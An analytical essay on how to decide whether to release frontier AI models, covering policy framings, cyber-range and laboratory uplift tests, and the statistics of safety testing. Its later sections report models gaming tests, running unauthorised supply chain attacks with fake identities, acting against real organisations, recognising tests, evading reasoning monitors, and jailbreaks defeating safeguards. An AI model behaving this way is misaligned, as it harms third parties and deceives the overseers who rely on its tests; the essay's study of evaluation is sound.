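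### National security and proliferation

Some people want to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and hostile states, as governments have long tried to do with the most dangerous technologies. Helen Toner rejects this approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, but she presents the case for it fairly. Proponents argue that AI that is good at coding and science could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. Some people will certainly try, society cannot yet reliably stop them, and a single success could be catastrophic, so only trusted people should have such models. Toner finds an unusually clear version of this view in a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into models.

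Under this framing, the default is to refuse access, and anyone who wants it has to show that they can be trusted. One advantage is the attention it directs to theft, which matters even if a company never releases the model. A disadvantage is that much of the evidence may be secret. Bateman and colleagues warned that classified evaluations make it harder for outsiders to trust the methods used.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted until the end of the month (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to a demonstration in which someone bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, the company replied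 that the demonstration had found only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. If Anthropic was right about the government's reasons, officials were comparing Fable 5 with a model whose safeguards held, while the company was comparing it with models anyone could already use. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the order was not public and that people disputed what had prompted it.

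Toner objects that restrictions on a fixed level of ability get harder to enforce every year. The best model at any given time is very expensive to train, but the cost of reproducing its abilities then falls quickly. If reproducing Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws cost $300 million at first, and the cost fell by two-thirds each year, it would be about $11 million after three years and about $1.2 million after five. To enforce the restriction, a government would have to watch a few large companies at first and eventually thousands of small ones. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land comes under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

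Toner would instead use the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it. For Mythos Preview, that would mean repairing software and training the operators of power grids and hospitals. Her position is closer to the opposing view than it seems, because even a temporary delay is worth having. When she questions people who call for nonproliferation, she often finds that they only want to hold back open releases for a year or two. She also concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, and that her argument doesn't cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

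### Learning through gradual deployment

People who want to learn from deployment would widen access in steps, because they expect real use to reveal what laboratory tests miss. Gabriel and colleagues' proposal for careful trial and error is an academic version of this view, and Project Glasswing comes close to it in practice. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reported what the company had learned in the first weeks and how it was thinking about releasing similar models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic offered trusted security teams the tools it had developed to help its partners find flaws faster.

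In a staged release, the developer has to justify each step by showing that the previous one went well. If the results are unclear, a cautious developer limits access to the current group, while a confident one expands it as planned. Supporters of staged release can therefore disagree about what to do by default when results are unclear.

Evidence from an early step can also mislead. If fifty vetted banks and software companies use Mythos Preview for three months without incident, Anthropic learns how such companies behave but very little about how criminals would, because the vetting kept them out.

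The AI Now Institute's criticism of after-the-fact enforcement applies here too. Investigations often start with a newspaper story, a whistleblower or a complaint, so people with a public platform are more likely to get redress. By then it may be too late to repair the damage.

Supporters can answer that a developer doesn't have to wait for complaints, since it can monitor use through its API and withdraw access. This answer holds if the monitoring works and the early mistakes are small. Bateman and colleagues found little public information about how common or effective such monitoring was. And if a single successful attack could shut down a power grid, the developer would learn of its mistake too late to prevent serious harm.

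### Competition

People who argue that "if we hold back, others will not" compare releasing a model with delaying it while a rival releases a similar one. This framing makes release the default, so anyone who wants to wait must show that waiting would make a difference. Supporters of the argument are right that a company can give up revenue and influence without making anyone safer.

Commentators often apply it to whole countries. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes Andrew Curran, who put Chinese models roughly nine months behind American ones in June 2026. Curran expected them to start closing the gap immediately if every American release had to be slow and staggered. Zvi, who wrote the piece, accepted the estimate but was less worried. He argued that a two-month delay would still leave a seven-month lead, and that the first few weeks would do almost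 no harm because a launch needs other preparations anyway. He added that slower releases don't slow the development of the next model. He would worry more if the delays grew much longer.

A more basic objection is that the argument can be self-fulfilling. If two developers each release early because they expect the other to, both expectations come true. Whether they can escape this depends partly on how they value the possible outcomes. Suppose each developer values the outcome at 3 if both wait, at 1 if both release, and at 0 if it waits while the other releases. If releasing alone is worth 4, each does better by releasing whatever the other does, so they need an enforceable agreement to wait.

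If releasing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the developer fears the consequences, a developer that trusts its rival to wait may do better by waiting too. If the rival waits with probability *q*, waiting is worth 3*q* on average and releasing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so waiting is better whenever *q* is above one half. Evidence about the rival's plans can change the developer's estimate of *q*, but it cannot settle how much the developer ought to value being first.

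Those who make the competition argument can reply that a developer seldom has good evidence that its rivals will wait, and that a developer that guesses wrong may not survive. This is a strong argument for seeking agreements that outsiders can verify, but a weaker one for releasing Mythos Preview immediately, unless a rival is about to release something similar.

### Fair access and concentration of power

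The decision to limit a powerful model to selected users can be framed as a question of who is denied access. Project Glasswing's partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. The programme also included $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The software developer Simon Willison, who reported these figures, broadly welcomed the idea but said it was bad news for people who were not trusted partners. Many of them live outside the United States. In June 2026, The Indian Express reported that Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview with a handful of Indian organisations but had not yet shared it with them.

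People who start from fairness compare groups. They ask which organisations have the model, who chose them and by what published criteria, and how well everyone else can defend themselves. Their default is access on equal terms, and anyone who excludes a group has to justify it. The same concern arises when a government chooses who gets access. Zvi reported that officials were going to approve access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 customer by customer, and feared that they would use these decisions as leverage for other things.

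Opponents of regulation worry about concentration too. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* quotes a 2025 speech in which US Vice President JD Vance said that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents". The Ada Lovelace Institute, which supports approval, acknowledges that high compliance costs may favour large companies.

Giving everyone equal access to a model means giving it to attackers too. A developer could also treat everyone outside the company equally by giving the model to none of them, but that would leave all the power with the developer. And unequal access can help people who don't have the model. If Microsoft uses Mythos Preview to fix security flaws in Windows, a clinic that runs Windows becomes safer as soon as it installs the update.

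But Microsoft won't repair software that a hospital wrote for itself or an old control system whose maker has gone out of business. The partners also gain experience and influence that software updates won't pass on to others. A fairer version of Glasswing could publish its criteria and reserve places for organisations with weak defences, without admitting everyone.

### Governing uses and strengthening defences

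All six framings focus on the model and who may have it. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should focus instead on resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. When computer worms began to spread through networks, software companies improved their operating systems, tested their programs automatically and paid people to report flaws, and nobody responded by restricting access to the internet. Tools that search for flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years, and they have become standard equipment for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit the early internet was rough, with 15-year-olds taking down leading shopping sites.

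They also object to restrictions on principle, because restrictions burden companies that are not directly responsible for what criminals do, often rest on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, and sometimes bypass the normal democratic process. Strengthening defences helps against every attacker, whatever tool they use. For biological attacks, for example, governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

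A second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that analysts should start from a harm and work back to its causes, instead of starting from a model and imagining what it might do. After Hurricane Katrina, attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, a flaw that Mythos Preview finds in a hospital's software does the most damage if the hospital has no backups and no staff who can restore its systems.

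The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. A developer has to decide about a release within weeks or months, while a small hospital may need years to modernise its computers. The comparison with earlier tools holds only if defenders get the model early enough and have people who can act on what it finds. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that restricting access might help in the short run. Resilience also costs money, and if the government doesn't pay, a hospital has to pay to protect itself from a technology it had no part in building.

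*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats adaptation as a complement to controls on models. Adaptation here means reducing the harm expected once a given ability has spread to a given extent. This is the more convincing position, because a delay only postpones attacks unless the time is used for repairs, which may come too late without the delay.

### The same facts under six framings

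The table applies each framing to Mythos Preview as it stood when Anthropic first offered it to its partners.

| Framing | Question | Evidence sought | Who must prove what | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness against control | Should Anthropic publish the weights? | Benefits and harms of earlier open models | Openness: critics must show serious harm. Control: Anthropic must show that it can manage the risks | Openness: publish. Control: keep them private |
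| Product safety | Is the model safe enough for its intended uses? | Agreed tests, a safety case, audits | Anthropic must show that it is safe enough | Don't sell it |
| National security | Who could use it to attack? | Intelligence about attackers, protection of the weights, speed of imitation | Anyone who wants access must show that they can be trusted | Refuse access |
| Gradual deployment | What would a slightly larger group of users reveal? | Usage records, incidents, repairs | Anthropic must show that the last step went well | Keep the current group |
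| Competition | How soon will a rival have the same ability? | Rivals' test results and release plans | Whoever wants to wait must show that it would help | Release it |
| Fair access | Who gains, and who remains exposed? | List of recipients, selection criteria, defences of everyone else | Whoever excludes a group must justify it | Offer it on equal terms |

The defaults under these framings range from selling the model to everyone to selling it to no one, even though the facts about the model are the same. But people with different framings can support the same action. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes requiring approval but considers early access for cyber defenders reasonable. Toner wants to give defenders time to adapt, and Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They would probably disagree again once Anthropic proposed giving the general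 public access.

### Disputes that evidence could narrow

Some disagreements between framings rest on testable predictions. Supporters of an approval gate trust pre-release tests more than supporters of gradual deployment do. Researchers could record predictions based on these tests and compare them with what happens as more people get access to the model. If the tests missed most of the serious failures, an approval gate would offer little protection.

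The dispute between restriction and resilience depends heavily on how long an ability takes to spread and how long defenders take to prepare. If low-cost models with Mythos Preview's abilities appear after twelve months and most hospitals can repair their systems in ten months, a temporary restriction would give most of them enough time. If the hospitals need three years, neither side has a good answer yet.

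Evidence about competition is harder to get. Researchers can observe whether rivals speed up when one developer waits, but there are few cases, and companies have reasons to mislead each other about their plans. Better data could also show whether developers of closed models catch people who misuse those models. The claim that they do is one of the main arguments for keeping models closed.

Other disputes would remain even with perfect information. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is usually wrong to restrict a company because criminals might misuse its product. The AI Now Institute thinks it is wrong to leave the public to discover the harm. They could agree on every statistic about Mythos Preview and still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Measurements also cannot determine how much a government should care about hospitals abroad.

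Experts disagree about how useful better tests would be. Bateman and colleagues report that some hope to show how close a model is to a danger zone, while others expect people to keep arguing about where the zone begins. They also warn that people who benefit from delay may exploit the limits of the evidence, as happened in disputes over tobacco and greenhouse gases. Anyone who asks for more tests should therefore say who may use the model while the tests are running.

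## What tests can establish before release

Testing comes closer than any other part of a release decision to giving definite answers, but a model's success on a test is easier to interpret than its failure. One successful attack on a test network proves that the model can carry out that attack, while ten failures may only mean that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

### Attacks on simulated networks

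The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures frontier models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers with security flaws. On most ranges the flaws form a chain, so an attacker must complete each step before the next. The model gets a starting point and a goal, then works without human help. Testers count how often it reaches the goal.

One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10. If the two models were equally able, nine successes in twenty attempts would be split at least this unevenly by chance about 7 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol is probably the better attacker, but ten attempts per model are too few to estimate well how much better.

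The range's main weakness, which more attempts would not have fixed, was that it imitated a small, poorly defended network. Nobody was watching for intruders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI later built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

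Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. A model starts on a separate machine with a network connection but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had done this in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

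Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. For a release decision, the realism of the test matters much more than this difference in success rate. The difference hardly matters because an attacker who can pay $168 once can usually pay it again if the first attempt fails.

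Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated software protected the machines, but no security staff responded to its alarms, and one of Windows' protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant them to reach only after breaking into other machines. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's admission that the models had therefore started from "a position of assumed compromise".

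Other conditions may have made the test harder. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that he warned the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

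The result supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, can take over a small, hardened, unmonitored network for about $168 once it can reach the internal systems. It does not establish how much of this ability a paying customer can use. OpenAI said that AISI had tested an early version and that the product had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI published its findings two weeks after the product went on sale, so the public could not use them to object before the release.

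### Failed attempts, budgets and the choice of tasks

A model's failure in a capability test is strong evidence that it lacks the capability only if the testers tried hard to draw it out. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Its fastest run cost about $50, which suggests that the run used more than 20 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at ten million, it would probably have recorded twelve failures and reported that the model could not complete the range.

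Ziosi and colleagues point out that prompts and tools also affect test results. A developer reporting that a model cannot do something should therefore say how much computing power and which tools the model had, and how hard staff tried to get it to succeed.

The choice of tasks determines how large the gap between two models looks. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a narrower gap on long attack scenarios, where Astra averaged 59 per cent and Sol 27 per cent. On many short exercises, both models did well, so the differences were even smaller. All three results can be correct, so someone could cite the short exercises to present Astra as a small step or Zero Energy to present it as a leap.

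Testing a model on real software avoids the question of whether the test target is realistic. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified all 81 as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). But experts were steering the model, so the result shows what a skilled team can do with it, not what a beginner could do.

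### How scoring changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR, an independent evaluator, summarises a model's ability in one number, the 50 per cent time horizon. It gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and records how consistently the model finishes each one. It then calculates the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains this method. A model with a two-hour horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself needs.

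When METR (2026) tried this on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

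| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Each way of scoring cheating has some merit. A customer who wants the work done as instructed will count cheating as failure, but this also marks down a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting cheating as success rewards a model for finding the answer instead of working it out. Discarding the attempts, which seems neutral, left METR without data on several of the long tasks that are most informative, so the interval in the middle row reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

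METR's standard method, chosen before the evaluation began, counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. But METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. A grading rule may have little effect on the result if only a few cases are doubtful, but it largely determines the result once they make up a large share of the important cases.

So a question that had looked like a puzzle no longer had an agreed test of success. METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is based partly on figures from the company that wanted to release the model.

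AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. This is especially awkward because those tests are meant to measure skill at breaking into systems. Read literally, METR's definition would also count the models that used the faulty router in Zero Energy as cheating. AISI disclosed the fault and counted those runs as successes, which makes sense because real companies also have badly configured routers. Using a hidden answer in a coding test is different, because an employer's real coding tasks don't come with one.

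### Whether a model helps a novice in the laboratory

A model that knows a lot of biology doesn't necessarily make a beginner better at it. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory procedures, but a beginner also has to ask the right questions, recognise a wrong answer and handle the equipment. Uplift trials measure how much a model changes people's performance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks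 that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with a model (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily arise by chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent. People with models also tended to get further before failing.

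Because there were so few complete successes, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied a novice's chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4. If their model is sound, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval). At the ends of that range, AI would have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

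Judging from this interval, the AI models of mid-2025 probably did not triple a novice's chance of completing such a task, but they could have doubled it. They are more likely to have helped than not, since Hong and colleagues put the probability of a multiplier above 1 at 85.5 per cent. The trial's failure to detect an effect therefore does not prove that the models gave no uplift.

The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success in the central tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to complete them, but the actual figure was about a third of that. At such low rates, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this trial had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that doubling.

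For the three central tasks together, the statistical model gave an interval of 0.69 to 2.35 for the multiplier on novices' success rate. If 66 of every 1,000 novices succeed with the internet alone, that interval implies that between about 45 and 155 would succeed with an AI model.

The trial differed from a real attempt to make a weapon in ways that affect what can be concluded from it. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the steps into one project. Participants also made limited use of the models. Two in five of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have gained more.

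Anyone deciding on a release in late 2026 also has to consider how old these models are. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The trial ended in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February. The trial provides a baseline for later ones, but its 2.62 is not an upper limit for a model a year newer.

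A British government summary of AISI's work was more definite. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* claimed that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. The two findings may be compatible, since AI could make some laboratory tasks possible for beginners without getting them through a whole sequence of tasks. But the trial is better evidence of the effect's size because it had a comparison group.

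### Models that go beyond their instructions

A model can also do harm that no user asked for. To test for this, evaluators give it a task with stated limits and opportunities to exceed them, then count how often it does. One violation proves the behaviour can occur, but the rate is harder to interpret.

AISI ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The test used a simulation so that the model could not reach live systems, and the classifiers that normally block attacks were switched off. AISI looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people build on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra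 invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The model often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Graders could disagree about whether the attack that followed was unauthorised, since a lenient one might blame the reply.

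Completing an attack also requires skill. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it lacked the skill to finish an attack, so the rise from zero to 29.2 per cent doesn't measure a change in willingness alone. But AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general more often than the earlier models, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's claim that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also reported a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks in Astra's system card, the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards.

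| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a supply chain attack outside the permitted scope, in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Went beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | OpenAI | About twice as many as Astra | About half as many as Sol |

These results are compatible because the tests put the models in different situations. A model may leave a forbidden server alone during a set exercise and still attack a software project when that looks like the best way to reach its goal. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall depends on which situations its tests covered and how common each is in real use. The launch announcement gave only the favourable comparison, and Socket objected that it left out the independent findings, which the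 system card did describe.

In November 2026, OpenAI published much lower figures for GPT-6 Cyber. They came from a honeypot, a test with a tempting target that the model has no permission to attack. OpenAI designed it after its models hacked into Hugging Face, to see whether a model will exceed its assigned scope when a task is very hard or impossible, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its scope in 0.07 per cent of graded runs, against 5.51 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its scope in every graded run.

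Nobody outside OpenAI had verified its benchmark results at launch. The honeypot figure may also not hold in other situations. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing the news site CyberScoop, reports that the model's training included a simulation that mimicked the Hugging Face incident. The model may have learned to respect limits in general, or only to avoid this sort of trap. Evaluators could find out by setting traps that look nothing like the ones used in training. AISI says that how to detect failures that earlier models never showed is an urgent and open technical question.

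The most realistic evidence came from an accident during AISI's July 2026 tests of seven models on two cyber ranges, where the models had live internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. Willison found this unsurprising because AISI had provided the internet connection and disabled the classifiers.

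Even these numbers are hard to interpret. OpenAI counted 19 separate events, two of which involved its model. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but that is an average across seven models, not the rate for any one of them. The instructions listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, so graders had to decide how to treat everything else. AISI could not responsibly repeat the test to get a better estimate, because the people affected had not agreed to take part. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which protects outsiders but makes the test less like the conditions in which customers will use the model.

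### The rule of three

GPT-6 Cyber's perfect score with safety instructions raises a general question, which is how high the true failure rate could be when testers have seen no failures at all. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as in the earlier example of a safeguard that blocked all 300 requests. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

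(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. Ten million uses is a modest number for a popular product, and at that rate it would produce 10,000 failures.

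If the failure rate were above 0.1 per cent, the testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing 3,000 clean trials. They can claim no more than that, however confident they feel about the model. The bound is not an estimate that the model will fail 10,000 times, because the true rate may be zero.

With one failure in *n* trials, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 4.7/*n*, so a single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. For GPT-6 Cyber, a rate of 0.07 per cent corresponds to about one violation in 1,400 runs. If OpenAI also ran 1,400 trials with the safety instructions and saw no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent, or one run in 470.

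To show with the same confidence that a model will fail no more than once in ten million uses on average, testers would need 30 million trials without a failure. If each trial cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the testing would cost about $5 billion. Short tests are far cheaper, but the failures that worry people most tend to occur in long tasks, where the model has many chances to act.

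The rule also doesn't account for how severe failures are. A bound that allows ten thousand failures could be adequate if they are rude answers, which would embarrass a company, but useless if they are attacks on power grids, which would be a catastrophe.

Testers can easily claim a tighter upper bound on a model's failure rate than their tests support. If they reword 30 requests a hundred times each, they get 3,000 trials, but a model that handles one version correctly will probably handle most of the others too. In the extreme case where all hundred versions of a request always produce the same result, they have only 30 independent trials and an upper bound of about 10 per cent.

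### Attackers and the testing of safeguards

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Attackers break this assumption because they look for inputs that fail. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets past a safeguard. Testers who try 3,000 random prompts have a 97 per cent chance of seeing no failures, while an attacker who tries 300,000 random prompts has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse that prompt and share it with others, so the one-in-100,000 failure rate no longer applies to the people who have it.

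Random sampling is a good way to estimate how often ordinary users will run into a failure, but it doesn't test well whether a safeguard can withstand attack. For that, evaluators have skilled people search for a way round the safeguard and measure how long they take. The British government's summary reported that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours, about 40 times as long, in the next. The testers could still bypass every system they tested in some way.

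The number of hours shows only what one team achieved against one version. A criminal group may be less skilled but have months to spend. A developer may close the gap that the testers found, and nobody will then know how long the next one will take to find. Automation can also make the figure out of date. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

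Open weights also let an attacker change the model itself. In October 2026, AISI tested open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore learns little from a test that only lets the attacker type prompts.

These results have to be read alongside the capability tests, because AISI usually measures capability with the safeguards off. Zero Energy shows what somebody could do with GPT-6.2 Astra after defeating its safeguards, and a safeguard test shows how hard it is to defeat them. The two figures aren't enough to calculate the probability of an attack. That also depends on how many people try and how persistent they are, which testers can't measure in a laboratory.

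### Models that recognise a test

Trials can also be unrepresentative if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. In April 2026, AISI reported that, despite its precautions, an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its recent research.

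Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine trials in ten. If testers run 3,000 trials and see no failures, only the 300 that the model mistook for real use are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use is then 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If the model recognises every trial, the testers cannot set an upper bound.

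Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack a software project because it expects nobody to get hurt. AISI named simulation awareness, which could have raised or lowered the 29.2 per cent figure, as the main limitation of its supply chain test. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that Astra might possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

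Evaluators can look for signs that a model has recognised a test in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This helps only if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers had instructed them to try. It had seen no evidence that they hid reasoning inside seemingly unrelated text. If the chain of thought never mentions a test, that is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the model has not recognised one.

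METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from a clean result, depending on whether they believe training has improved the model's behaviour or its ability to hide misbehaviour. METR thinks that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell the difference, which conventional tests before release do not provide.

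Testers can also make tests harder for a model to recognise by imitating real work, as OpenAI did with its 54,000 coding tasks. But ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, and adding such chances makes the tasks less ordinary and easier to recognise as tests.

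## How much risk is acceptable, and compared with what

AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network in all 12 attempts. Deciding whether OpenAI should sell the model also requires judging how much risk is too much, and whether to count all the risk from the model or only what it adds to the risk from models already on sale. Tests cannot settle either question, but people can state their answers precisely enough for others to check them against test results.

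### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A company can set a limit in advance on the risk of harm it will accept from a model, or on what the model can do before its release requires stronger protection. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls the first limit a risk threshold and the second a capability threshold. For example, a risk threshold might be an increase of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack. A capability threshold for the same danger might be the ability to take over a well-defended network without human help.

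Older industries have risk thresholds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may happen no more than once per billion flight-hours in American aviation. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

Engineers in these industries can estimate such small probabilities because they have decades of records on how often parts fail. An AI developer would have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how skilled they are, how many will get past the safeguards and how well their victims can defend themselves. The developer can test what a model can do without knowing any of this, which is the main reason companies mostly use capability thresholds. But a capability can become more or less dangerous while the threshold stays the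 same. For example, skill at exploiting old hospital software matters less once hospitals have replaced the software.

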